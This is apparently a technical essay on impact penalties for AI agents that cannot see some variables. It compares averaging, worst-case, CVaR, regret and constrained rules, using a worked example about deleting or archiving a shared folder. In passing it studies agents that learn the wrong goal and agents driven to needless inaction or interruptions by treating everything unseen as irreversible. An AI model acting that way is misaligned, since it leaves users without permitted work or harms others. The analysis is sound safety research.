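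## Should unseen outside variables be averaged over or assumed to be at their worst?

Averaging suits outside variables whose probabilities the designers can estimate. Assuming the worst protects people when those estimates may be badly wrong, but it can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Several rules fall between the two. No published experiment appears to have compared these approaches for a reachability or attainable-utility penalty in a world with hidden states, so the case for each rests on theory, small examples and tests in related fields.

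### Treating chance as a fixed unknown

All of these rules need a list of hidden possibilities. Some outside variables are already settled, such as whether another team's job depends on a folder. Others are chance events still to come, such as whether somebody will walk in and eat the sushi. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) proved that designers can treat both the same way. For any finite number of steps, every POMDP has an equivalent whose only uncertainty is about the initial state, and that state and the agent's actions determine everything afterwards.

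The construction draws all random outcomes in advance and stores them as a list in the hidden state. The list gives the next state for every combination of state, action and step, and the observation for every combination of state and step. Its probability is the product of the original probabilities of those outcomes. The agent learns about the list only as events unfold.

The resulting model is enormous. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent chooses once between two actions in a world with five states. The general construction turns this into about 488 million states, although a version built by hand needs only eight. The number of states also grows with each additional step. Designers would therefore use the theorem to justify modelling a few outside variables as fixed unknowns rather than run the full construction.

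Armstrong proves that several agents facing the same random draws but acting differently could not distinguish the original model from the rewritten one, even by comparing what they saw. Proving this for a single agent would not be enough, because a penalty compares acting with doing nothing in the same world.

However, the construction draws a separate random outcome for each action, which can produce a penalty where the agent has no effect. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of eating the sushi whatever the agent does, and the model records this as a 0.1 chance that the sushi disappears after any action. The rewritten model draws one outcome for the case where the agent acts and another for the case where it waits. With probability $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, the person eats the sushi only if the agent acts. If losing the sushi counts as 1, a harmless action gets an average truncated penalty of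 0.09. Designers can prevent this by modelling the person's intention as a single hidden fact that stays the same whatever the agent does. Krakovna's argument for comparing the action with what that person would in fact have done also requires this.

### The folder example under five rules

Let $d(s,a)$ be the penalty for action $a$ when the hidden state is $s$. The expected-loss penalty averages it over the agent's belief, and the worst-case penalty takes the largest value among the states that the agent considers possible:

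$$P_{\text{exp}}(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,d(s,a)\qquad\qquad P_{\text{worst}}(b,a)=\max_{s:\,b(s)>0}d(s,a)$$

For AUP, the expected-loss penalty is version A.

In a new version of the folder example, deleting the folder earns 1 and archiving it earns 0.6. If the other team's job depends on the folder, deleting it has a penalty of 1, while archiving it has a penalty of 0.1 because the job stops only until somebody restores the folder. Otherwise neither action has a penalty. The scaling factor $\beta$ is 5, and the probability that the job depends on the folder is 0.1.

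| Action | Net value: job depends | Net value: job does not | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Archive | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging narrowly favours archiving, but evidence can change this choice. Deletion has the higher average when the probability of dependence is below $0.4/4.5$, or about 0.089. If the agent reads the access log and finds no mark, the probability falls to 0.012, and deletion averages 0.94 against 0.59 for archiving. If it finds the mark, the probability rises to 0.5, and archiving averages 0.35 against −1.5 for deletion. The worst-case rule archives the folder in both cases, because one reading of the log never rules out dependence.

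Regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best action for the true hidden state. If the job depends on the folder, archiving is best and deletion has a regret of 4.1. If the job does not depend on it, deletion is best and archiving has a regret of 0.4. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is archiving.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes. The designers choose a fraction $\alpha$, and the rule averages over only the worst $\alpha$ of the probability. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use the standard definition for a random cost $X$:

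$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf_{w}\left\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X-w,0)\right]\right\}$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary average. With $\alpha=0.25$, the worst quarter of the belief consists of the 0.1 probability that the job depends on the folder and 0.15 of the probability that it does not. The penalty for deletion is therefore $0.1/0.25=0.4$, compared with an average of 0.1. Deletion then has a net value of −1, and archiving has 0.4. Once $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less, the worst fraction contains only cases where the job depends on the folder, so CVaR equals the worst case.

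When harm occurs in only one hidden state, as it does here, CVaR divides the average penalty by $\alpha$, up to a limit set by the worst case. Below that limit, designers could get the same result by raising $\beta$ from 5 to 20, so the rule and $\beta$ can't be chosen independently. With $\beta$ below about 0.44, even an agent using the worst-case rule deletes the folder.

The last rule mixes the best and worst expectations. Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, applies it to decision makers who do not know which probabilities are correct. They have an ambiguity set, which is the set $\mathcal{M}$ of models they consider plausible, and a pessimism weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

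$$\kappa\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbb{E}_m[v(a)]+(1-\kappa)\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbb{E}_m[v(a)]$$

Here $v(a)$ is the net value of action $a$. Suppose the designers know only that the probability of dependence is between 0.01 and 0.3. The expected value of deletion then ranges from −0.5 to 0.95, and that of archiving from 0.45 to about 0.6. Deletion scores higher if $\kappa$ is below about 0.27. If the designers can narrow the range to between 0.01 and 0.05, deletion scores higher even with full pessimism, at 0.75 compared with 0.575 for archiving.

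If designers know nothing about the probability of dependence, its range runs from 0 to 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary average with the pessimism weight $\kappa$ in place of that probability. The formula then favors deletion when $\kappa$ is below 0.089. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) mentions a proposal by Strat to interpret the pessimism weight as a subjective probability that the uncertainty will turn out badly. Designers who adopt the mix because they have no probability may therefore have to supply something very similar to a probability anyway.

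### What averaging tolerates

Averaging uses everything the agent knows, and an ordinary POMDP planner can handle it. But the agent's belief may be wrong. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to another team depending on a folder, when the true frequency for such folders is 0.2. It deletes them, which has a true average value of 0, when archiving them would have been worth 0.5. Designers may have good statistics on how often disks fail, but they are unlikely to have any on how often other teams depend on a folder without telling anyone.

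Averaging also lets an agent risk rare disasters, even when its belief is correct. Relative reachability is never more than 1, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm adds at most 0.001 to the penalty before scaling, however many people the harm would affect. An agent that tidies 10,000 folders, each with a 1% chance of supporting somebody's job, will delete them all and break about 100 jobs. By the designers' numbers, this is the right choice, because deleting earns 4,000 more than archiving and adds only about 450 in penalties. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable would have to change either $\beta$ or the averaging rule.

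Learning makes this worse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because the situations that would expose the mistake are rare in training. In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The paper proves that if the situations that expose the mistake are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still score within any given small margin of the best average. Training that comes close to minimising the largest expected regret rules this out, because it counts a mistake in full however rarely those situations occur.

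In the folder example, always deleting falls only 0.05 short of the best average, so a training process that stops within 0.05 of the optimum could produce an agent that ignores the other team. That agent has a regret of 4.1 whenever the job depends on the folder, which training on regret would penalise heavily. In their maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that current regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn mazes, though they did not always find the policy the theory guarantees. The basic theorem assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in. The guarantee is weaker under partial observability, because even the best single policy may have some regret.

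CVaR gives weight to rare harm more directly, but its effect depends on where designers apply it. They can apply it to the total cost of a run, to the value of the beliefs the agent may hold next (iterated CVaR), or to the cost of the current action across the states the agent may be in now. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), also by Pariente and Indelman, reports that planners using iterated CVaR had lower tail risk on standard POMDP test problems than planners that maximised the average. But iterated CVaR still averages the immediate cost over the current belief, so a penalty applied at the moment the folder is deleted stays at 0.1.

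Applying CVaR to the current state, as Pariente and Indelman do in the later paper, raises that penalty. It changes only the cost calculation, so designers can keep an existing planner. The error from sampling future beliefs does not depend on $\alpha$, whereas for iterated CVaR the error bound can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ at every step, or ten billion over ten steps with $\alpha=0.1$.

Sampling remains a problem, as it was for the planning heuristics of Bryce and colleagues. If a possibility has probability 0.001, a random sample of 100 states will miss it about nine times in ten, and no rule can then give it any weight. Pariente and Indelman's approximation guarantee therefore requires the sampling error to be smaller than $\alpha$.

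### What counts as possible

A worst-case rule needs only a list of what is possible, not probabilities. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best worst-case value an agent can secure depends only on which states have nonzero probability (the belief support), not on how likely each one is. Errors in the size of a nonzero probability therefore don't affect the rule, but a possibility with a probability of one in a million counts as much as one with a probability of one half.

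Armstrong's theorem makes this more serious because it lets designers model any chance event as a hidden state. Suppose the archive loses one folder in a million. If designers model this as chance, the penalty for archiving hardly changes. If they model it as a settled but unknown fact about the archive, the worst case for archiving is a lost folder and a broken job, with a net value of $0.6-5=-4.4$, so the agent does nothing. The two models give the same predictions, so designers using the worst-case rule must decide which kinds of bad luck to count. With an inaction baseline, doing nothing has no penalty in any hidden state, so an agent that considers enough possibilities will always prefer it. Treating every unseen change as impossible to undo is an extreme case of this.

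Designers can limit the problem by taking the worst case over a set of beliefs. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, call this an adversarial-belief POMDP. The agent chooses one policy to maximise its expected reward under the least favourable initial belief in a set $B$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{b\in B}V^\pi_b$$

Bovy and colleagues motivate their work with a case in which experts disagree about how an endangered bird population will respond to conservation measures. Each expert supplies a different POMDP, and nobody can say who is most likely to be right. Bovy and colleagues prove that designers can convert any finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations into a single POMDP with a set of initial beliefs, by making the identity of the correct model part of the hidden state. This fits well with Armstrong's result, because designers can then express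 uncertainty about an outside variable as a set of initial beliefs about it. They also adapt heuristic search value iteration to compute good policies.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) shows that different assumptions about the uncertainty lead to different optimal policies and values. One such assumption is whether the worst case must stay the same over time. Suppose another team's job uses exactly one of two folders, and the agent doesn't know which. Deleting both breaks the job, for a total penalty of 1. A rule that picks the worst hidden state again at each step gives a penalty of 1 for each deletion, or 2 in total, even though no single hidden state makes both deletions harmful.

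Bovy and colleagues avoid this by fixing the model for the whole run, and they criticise earlier robust methods as unsuitable or too conservative for such problems. Applying CVaR to each immediate cost has the same fault. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, it also gives a total penalty of 2 for the two folders. Any penalty that takes the worst case separately for each action, including $P_{\text{worst}}$, does the same.

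Worst-case rules also assume penalties in different hidden states are on the same scale. Bovy and colleagues warn that if one expert uses larger numbers than the others, the policy may be biased towards that expert's model. If designers measured harm to one team in broken jobs and harm to another in lost records, the worst case would almost always concern the lost records.

Saghafian argues that the worst-case rule is typically too conservative and finds that, to minimize the reward lost by not knowing the true model, a decision maker should choose a pessimism weight strictly between 0 and 1. That result concerns ordinary reward and doesn't establish how much weight designers should give to harm to others.

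*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) trains language models to act in ambiguous POMDPs. The intended application is medical treatment, where the data may leave out some causes. The paper's equation applies the pessimism weight to the model of what happens next, but averages the immediate reward over the belief. The pessimism would therefore not affect an immediate penalty that depends on a hidden fact, just as it doesn't with iterated CVaR.

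### What regret adds, and what it depends on

Assuming the worst case sometimes gives no guidance. Suppose the disk may have a hidden fault that would make the net value −10 whatever the agent does. The worst-case value of every action is then −10, so deleting the folder and archiving it rank equally. The fault doesn't affect the ranking under minimax regret, because no action would have done better, and archiving still ranks first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on the worst-case value can fail in a similar way when even the best policy does badly in some situations.

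*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared minimax regret with the worst-case rule for agents uncertain about the reward function. Minimax regret produced policies with much lower true regret, though they took significantly longer to compute. Measuring success by regret favoured minimax regret, which is designed to limit it. The comparison therefore shows that the worst-case rule can give up a lot of value, but not that it protects people less.

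Minimax regret has a fault that matters for side effects, because the choice between two actions can depend on a third that the agent would never take. Suppose the agent could also wipe the whole shared drive, which is worth 6 if the other team doesn't depend on the drive and −94 if it does. The best possible value when nobody depends on anything is now 6, so the largest regret is 5.4 for archiving and 5 for deleting the folder. An agent using minimax regret now deletes the folder, so access to a more destructive command has made it less careful with an ordinary one. Adding the third action doesn't change how the average or the worst case ranks the original actions.

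### Guarantees and limits on expected harm

Designers can also keep the average as the objective and add a minimum that the agent must always achieve. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that faces one of two types of ore, the first with probability 0.9. Reaching the ore is worth 100, but each step of delay halves the value. The robot can use a method that works on only one type and fails catastrophically on the other, or a safe method that works 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. It can also spend a step identifying the ore with a sensor.

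Gambling on the more likely type has the highest average, 45, but a worst case of 0. Using the sensor first always gives 25. If the robot must always get at least 5, the best plan is to try the safe method twice and then use the sensor, which averages 37 and never yields less than 6.25. The robot has to remember how much of the guarantee it still needs, because its belief is the same after one failed attempt as after two.

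A guarantee like this would improve on the plain worst-case rule in the folder example. Suppose the agent can read the full log without reducing its net value, and learn for certain whether the job depends on the folder. Reading the log and then choosing the better action is worth 0.1 in the worst case and 0.91 on average. Archiving without reading the log is also worth 0.1 in the worst case, but only 0.55 on average. A pure worst-case agent has no reason to prefer reading the log. An agent that maximises the average subject to a guaranteed net value of at least 0 reads the log, and deletes the folder only if nobody needs it.

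The method of Chatterjee and colleagues works efficiently when the agent can observe its rewards, so that states that look alike give the same reward. A penalty for breaking an unseen job does not meet this condition, and without it, computing the exact guarantee is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in automata theory. An agent can still use a lower bound, which keeps the guarantee but may rule out some safe actions.

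A softer approach is to limit the expected harm. A constrained POMDP maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a threshold. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) show that this can have perverse results, which they call stochastic self-destruction. In their example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause damage that costs 10. The expected cost must stay below 5 (or at most 5 in the worked version). The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, yet the optimal policy still enters it. The low expected cost when the sensor indicates no rocks offsets this high cost, so the average at the start is within the limit.

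The same thing happens with the folder if the designers replace the scaled penalty with a limit of 0.1 on the expected penalty. At the start, a plan to delete the folder whatever the access log shows has an expected penalty of exactly 0.1 and earns the full reward of 1. If the agent then reads the log, sees the mark and learns that the expected penalty is now 0.5, it will still delete the folder. If it made a new plan then with the same limit, it would archive the folder instead, so its behaviour depends on when it plans. Such limits can also lead the agent to choose at random. With no log and a limit of 0.05, the best policy deletes the folder with probability $4/9$.

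Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit again after every observation, counting the expected penalty so far. With a limit of 0.1, the agent then archives the folder if it sees the mark and deletes it otherwise. The average reward falls from 1 to about 0.93, and the expected penalty falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. They also prove that the agent can do as well as possible under these limits without choosing at random. An agent that subtracts a scaled penalty from its reward avoids the original problem too, because a low penalty in one case doesn't permit a higher one in another. After seeing the mark, it scores deletion at −1.5 and archiving at 0.35, so it archives the folder.

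### The closest test with side effects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, come closest to testing these rules on side effects. Their agent finishes its task, and others then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent has a probability distribution over value functions, each of which says how good a final state would be for somebody who might come next. It receives extra reward for the average of these values or for the lowest of them. A third formula uses

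$$\sum_V P(V)\min\left(V(s'),V(s_0)\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is the final one. Since the average value of $s_0$ is fixed, this is the same as subtracting the average truncated loss relative to the start. It is therefore an expected-loss penalty with a starting-state baseline, applied to other people's prospects instead of the agent's own.

In a gridworld, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the next player, who may enter from any of several places. If the agent uses the average, it leaves the doll near most of the possible players. If it uses the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any of them could face is as short as possible. If it uses the third formula, it returns the doll to its original place, because any other place would be worse for at least one of them.

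The example shows that the rules can lead to different behaviour, but it covers a single map and includes no measure of which rule did better. It also does not compare an expected-loss penalty with a worst-case one, because the formulas using the average and the lowest value both reward the agent for helping, and only the third formula ignores improvements. The agent sees the whole grid and is uncertain only about whose interests will count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how an agent would obtain a realistic distribution over value functions, and that some of their formulas can give it a reason never to finish its task. The gridworld experiments of Krakovna and colleagues had no unseen outside variables to average over or assume the worst about.

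## What follows from treating everything unobserved as irreversible?

Treating everything unobserved as irreversible can make an agent do nothing or ignore the damage it may do, depending on where in the penalty the designers apply the assumption. Under this assumption, the penalty counts an unobserved variable as permanently lost if an action may affect it. This is stricter than the worst-case rule, which assumes the most harmful hidden state but still credits the agent for whatever it could undo in that state.

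In the folder example, with the same rewards and $\beta=5$ as before, archiving has a penalty of only 0.1 even if another team's job depends on the folder, because somebody can restore the folder. If the designers count archiving as permanent, the penalty rises to 1, the same as for deletion.

| Action | Worst case: archive recoverable | Worst case: archive permanent | Average: archive recoverable | Average: archive permanent |
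|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −4 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Archive | 0.1 | −4.4 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the true penalties, a worst-case agent archives the folder. With the assumption, the worst-case value of archiving falls from 0.1 to −4.4 and the agent does nothing. The worst-case rule is the same in both calculations, so it is the assumption that removes the cautious option. (Listing a faulty archive among the possible hidden states has the same effect, but the designers can choose to leave it out.)

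An agent that averages over its belief becomes less careful, because it no longer gets any credit for choosing an action that somebody could undo. It would have archived the folder, but treating everything unobserved as irreversible lowers the average value of archiving to 0.1, so it deletes the folder instead.

### Applying the assumption to one side or both

Designers can apply the assumption only to the result of the action, or to the baseline as well. Suppose there are $n$ outside variables, each with a condition worth preserving, such as "the other team's job can run". Let $R_j^{a}$ be the reachability of condition $j$ after action $a$, and $R_j^{\varnothing}$ its reachability after doing nothing. Relative reachability is then

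$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\left(R_j^{\varnothing}-R_j^{a},\,0\right)$$

The one-sided form of the assumption sets $R_j^{a}$ to 0 for every condition that the action may affect and leaves $R_j^{\varnothing}$ at 1. Each of these conditions then adds its maximum of $1/n$ to the penalty, whether the action deletes a folder, archives it or only renames it. Designers can rarely prove that an action has no effect on anything unseen, so doing nothing may be the only action without a large penalty.

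The two-sided form sets both quantities to 0, on the grounds that an agent that can't see the job has no assurance that the job could run even if the agent did nothing. The loss is then $0-0$ for every unseen condition, so the agent gets no penalty for breaking the job and deletes the folder whatever the value of $\beta$. AUP has the same problem if the designers set the attainable value of every goal about unseen things to zero on both sides.

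Designers could easily end up with the two-sided form by accident. If they write one reachability function that returns 0 for anything unseen, the penalty uses it for both the action and the baseline, and the terms cancel. The unreachability measure, $1-R(s;s')$, has no second term to cancel, so the same function would give it the maximum value of 1 for every departure from the baseline.

### Published methods that behave in similar ways

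The unreachability measure gives one broken vase the same penalty as a hundred, and it failed in the box world for a similar reason. Krakovna and colleagues explain that even pushing the box to the right is strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but ends up on the other side of it. Both routes therefore have a penalty of 1. The agent also loses 1 for each step, so it chooses the shorter route and leaves the box stuck in the corner. An agent that treats archiving and deletion as equally permanent would also choose between them by task reward alone.

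The code that Krakovna and colleagues used for relative reachability begins with something close to the two-sided form. It stores the reachability of every state from every other state in a table, which at first contains 1 for reaching a state from itself and 0 for everything else. After any departure from the baseline, the only state that counts as less reachable is therefore the baseline state itself. The relative reachability penalty is $1/|S|$, or 0.001 in a world with 1,000 states, whether the agent has moved a chair or burned down the building. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

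This did little harm in the gridworlds, where the agent could explore over thousands of episodes and updated the table after every move. But an agent that cannot see another team's job never sees the job restart after somebody restores a folder, so it has no evidence to correct those entries. The penalty's effect then depends on which side of the comparison the agent knows better. If it has learned what is possible with the folder in place but not what is possible after archiving it, the penalty resembles the one-sided form. If it has learned neither, the penalty stays close to the two-sided form.

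Turner gave an extreme example of an unseen change in the online discussion about whether AUP depends on states. A person can either rotate a huge shell of the universe that will always be inaccessible, or ruin the Earth except for what that person needs to survive. Turner argued that the rotation has the greatest possible impact under relative reachability. The shell is in its original position in every state the person could otherwise have reached, so rotating it makes all of those states unreachable. Ruining the Earth can leave some of them reachable, because the Earth is ruined in those states anyway. Attainable utility, calculated for the person's own goals, more sensibly ranks ruining the Earth as the greater impact, because the person could never have done anything with the shell.

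The shell is a good reason not to count every unseen change as a loss. However, another team's job may also be out of the agent's sight and control, and it matters a great deal to that team. AUP counts changes to the shell or the job only if an auxiliary goal concerns them. Relative reachability can also leave out the shell if the designers replace complete states with conditions such as "the job can run".

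Under the limit on scaled penalties in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a large enough penalty for affecting anything unseen would force the agent to do nothing if the scale stayed fixed. The scale is set by a reference action, running a paperclip machine, which may draw power from a grid the agent cannot see. If the one-sided assumption gives the reference action the same maximum penalty as every other action, each has a scaled penalty of $1/N$, where $N$ is the agent's budget. With $N=1$, the agent has nothing to gain by acting. With $N=10$, it will take any single action that adds more than 0.1 to its task utility, however destructive.

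The same post considers the opposite extreme, an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. Since this agent can undo anything, no action changes what it can attain. The unit of impact is therefore zero, and Turner's safeguard stops the agent. Turner calls this result trivial, but the safeguard would also stop an agent if the two-sided assumption had reduced all its penalties to zero. It would not stop an agent that sees enough of the world for the reference action to still have a small penalty.

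### A hundred unseen teams

The assumption also ignores how likely harm is. Suppose an action has a 0.001 probability of harming each of 100 other teams that the agent cannot see. If the risks are independent, the probability of harming at least one team is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095. The expected number of teams harmed is $100\times0.001=0.1$. Under the assumption, all 100 teams count as harmed, which is 1,000 times the expected number.

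| Chance of harming each team | Expected number harmed | Chance of harming at least one | Number counted under the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99997 | 100 |

Reducing the risk to each team from 0.1 to 0.00001 leaves the count at 100, so the agent has no reason to look for a safer method. The assumption can also lead the agent to rank actions in the wrong order. An action that is certain to break one team's job and cannot affect anyone else has a count of 1, while the action with a 0.001 risk to each of 100 teams has a count of 100, even though the first action's expected harm is ten times greater.

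Designers cannot fix this by lowering $\beta$. If each broken job counts as 1 and $\beta$ is 5, the expected penalty for the action with the 0.001 risk is 0.5, so the agent will take that action for a task reward of 1. Under the assumption, the penalty is 500. To make the agent act, the designers would have to set $\beta$ below 0.01, and then the penalty for an action certain to destroy one team's job would be less than 0.01.

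The worst-case rule also gives deleting a folder a penalty of 100 if all 100 teams might depend on it. But the rule still distinguishes between deletion and archiving. If archiving has a penalty of 0.1 per dependent team, its worst case is 10, whereas the blanket assumption gives both actions a penalty of 100.

### When the assumption is defensible

Treating everything unobserved as irreversible makes most sense when the possible loss is enormous and nobody has evidence about whether it could be reversed. Suppose an action gains $g$ and, with probability $q$, also causes an irreversible loss of $L$ on the same scale. If there are no other harms, the action is worth taking on average only when $q<g/L$. With $g=1$ and $L=1{,}000{,}000$, the probability must be below one in a million.

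An agent rarely has enough experience to be that sure. If it has taken the action $n$ times without a loss, it can be 95% confident that $q$ is below a given value only if $(1-q)^n\le0.05$ at that value. This takes about $3/q$ trials, or three million when $q$ is one in a million. Until somebody has that evidence, or a good theoretical reason to think the loss impossible, refusing to act gives up a gain of 1 to avoid risking a loss a million times as large. This argument also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If inaction could lead to a comparable loss, treating everything unobserved as irreversible might rule out the action that would prevent it.

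The stakes in the folder example are lower, and evidence is much easier to obtain. Let $q$ now be the probability that the archive fails to restore a folder. If the job depends on the folder, archiving has an average net value of $0.1-4.5q$, which is positive when $q$ is below about 0.022. The agent could archive and restore 134 dummy folders, and if none failed, it would have 95% confidence that $q$ was low enough. It would then have little reason to keep treating archiving as permanent, provided that the dummy folders resembled the real one.

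*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) also distinguishes between tolerable and severe harm. It studies agents that learn about side effects after deployment, and limits its methods to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Designers can let an agent learn from dirtying a rug, but not from causing a disaster.

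### Asking which features may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a method that starts from a strict ban and relaxes it by asking the user questions. The user has told the agent that it may change some features of the world and must not change others. The agent treats all remaining features as off limits until the user permits a change. It knows how the world works and what its actions do, so it is uncertain about what the user permits, not about hidden facts.

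In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. Taking the fastest route would dirty a clean carpet. On the other routes, the robot has to open a door, and on some it also has to move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot does not know whether the user would object to any of these changes. Asking about every object in the building would be tedious for the user, so the robot needs to find the questions that matter.

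The first algorithm, DomPolicies, finds the features worth asking about. It plans as though every unknown feature were free to change, and finds the route across the carpet. It then locks the carpet, plans again, and finds a route that moves a box and opens a door. It keeps locking different combinations of the features it has found until no new ones appear. In the example it finds four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. It ignores a third box and another door because no best route would change them, whatever the user permitted. The algorithm may have to check every combination of relevant features, but here it could skip 11 of the 16.

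The second algorithm, MMRQ-k, chooses a single question about $k$ features. It looks for the question with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most that the agent could lose by asking this question instead of a better one. For a question about a set of features $Q$, the maximum regret is

$$\text{MR}(Q)=\max_{\pi}\left[V^{\pi}-V^*\left(Q\cap F(\pi)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the policies DomPolicies found that change at most $k$ unknown features. $F(\pi)$ is the set of unknown features that $\pi$ changes, $V^\pi$ is the value of $\pi$, and $V^*(X)$ is the best value the agent can achieve if it changes no unknown features outside $X$.

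Suppose a robot has a permitted route that takes 10 minutes, a route across a carpet that takes 4, and a route through a closed door that takes 7. It can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. The robot then takes 10 minutes instead of 7, a regret of 3. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is locked and the carpet is free. The robot then takes 10 minutes instead of 4, a regret of 6. It therefore asks about the carpet.

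*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* had already used minimax regret to choose questions about an uncertain reward function, and found that this focused the questions on the parts of the function that mattered most. Zhang and colleagues tested their version on 1,500 small grids with ten randomly placed carpets and at least one permitted route. MMRQ-k found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and, as $k$ grew, needed less computation than that search. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant.

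They also discuss revertible features, a category between free and locked. The agent may change a revertible feature as long as it restores the original value by the end of the episode. For example, the robot may open a door if it closes it again. This addresses the main fault of the blanket assumption, because an agent that may archive a folder and later put it back doesn't have to treat archiving like deletion.

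The 2018 method for choosing questions was designed for an agent that already has a permitted way to do its task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers an agent that starts without one. The agent assigns each feature a probability of being free and tries to ask as few questions as possible. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

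In one example, two routes lead to a switch. Both change feature 1, the upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower route also changes feature 3. The probability that the user permits a change is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. A simple strategy is to pick the route most likely to be permitted and ask first about the feature on it that the user is most likely to permit changing, which is feature 2 or 3. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about feature 1 first takes only 1.7 on average, because a refusal rules out both routes.

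Their set-cover heuristic generalises this idea. It gives priority to features that would remove several obstacles to a permitted policy if free, or rule out several policies if locked. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this heuristic and a more elaborate one needed only slightly more questions than the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either heuristic.

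Both methods work only if the agent knows which features its actions will change. In the folder example, asking "may I break the other team's job?" is pointless when the agent does not know whether a job depends on the folder. It should ask whether anyone uses the folder, but its own user may not know, and the user's permission to delete the folder is not evidence about whether the other team needs it.

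The blanket assumption also makes an agent overvalue such an answer. With the true penalties, an averaging agent that learns for certain whether the job depends on the folder improves its expected result from 0.55 to 0.91, so the answer is worth 0.36. A worst-case agent that regards archiving as permanent does nothing without an answer, so by the same probabilities, being able to ask improves its expected result from 0 to 0.9. An agent under the assumption would therefore interrupt people even when the answer is not worth the interruption.

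### Learning from feedback

An agent can learn from people's reactions which actions cause harm, instead of asking in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues let an agent collect feedback, use it to predict the penalty for each action, and then plan again. The agent puts its task first, but it may give up a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects. The designers calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects completely as the difference between the best task value with all actions available and the best task value without the harmful ones. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, no amount of slack is enough.

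They compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds, one where an agent pushing a box may dirty a rug and one where a car driving fast through puddles may splash pedestrians. Corrections, in which a person watches the agent and replaces its bad actions with acceptable ones, needed the fewest examples. Asking a person for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions, or for approval of them, greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave the agent no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. After each correction, though, the agent makes a small blanket assumption that every other action in that state is unacceptable.

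Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a modified relative-reachability penalty that used a learned model of side effects. The penalty did poorly no matter how much feedback the model received. With a perfect model, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. In these tests, the main obstacle was the agent's limited knowledge of what its actions would do.

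Hidden features limit this kind of learning. When the experimenters hid the floor type from the box-pushing agent, it received feedback that the same action in what looked like the same state was sometimes harmful and sometimes not, and it became worse at avoiding side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one state in the agent's model covers several real situations. In the folder example, if one folder in ten supports another team's job, the agent would learn a penalty of 0.1 for deletion. This equals the expected-loss penalty, but it comes from experience instead of the designers' estimates.

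The learned penalty is correct only if people report all the harm. Suppose the agent hears about 60% of broken jobs and treats silence as evidence that nothing went wrong. It then learns a penalty of 0.06 for deletion and 0.006 for archiving, which gives net values of 0.7 and 0.57. It deletes the folder, although archiving has the higher true average (0.55 against 0.5). Learning from incomplete feedback therefore understates harm, which is the opposite error from treating everything unseen as irreversible.

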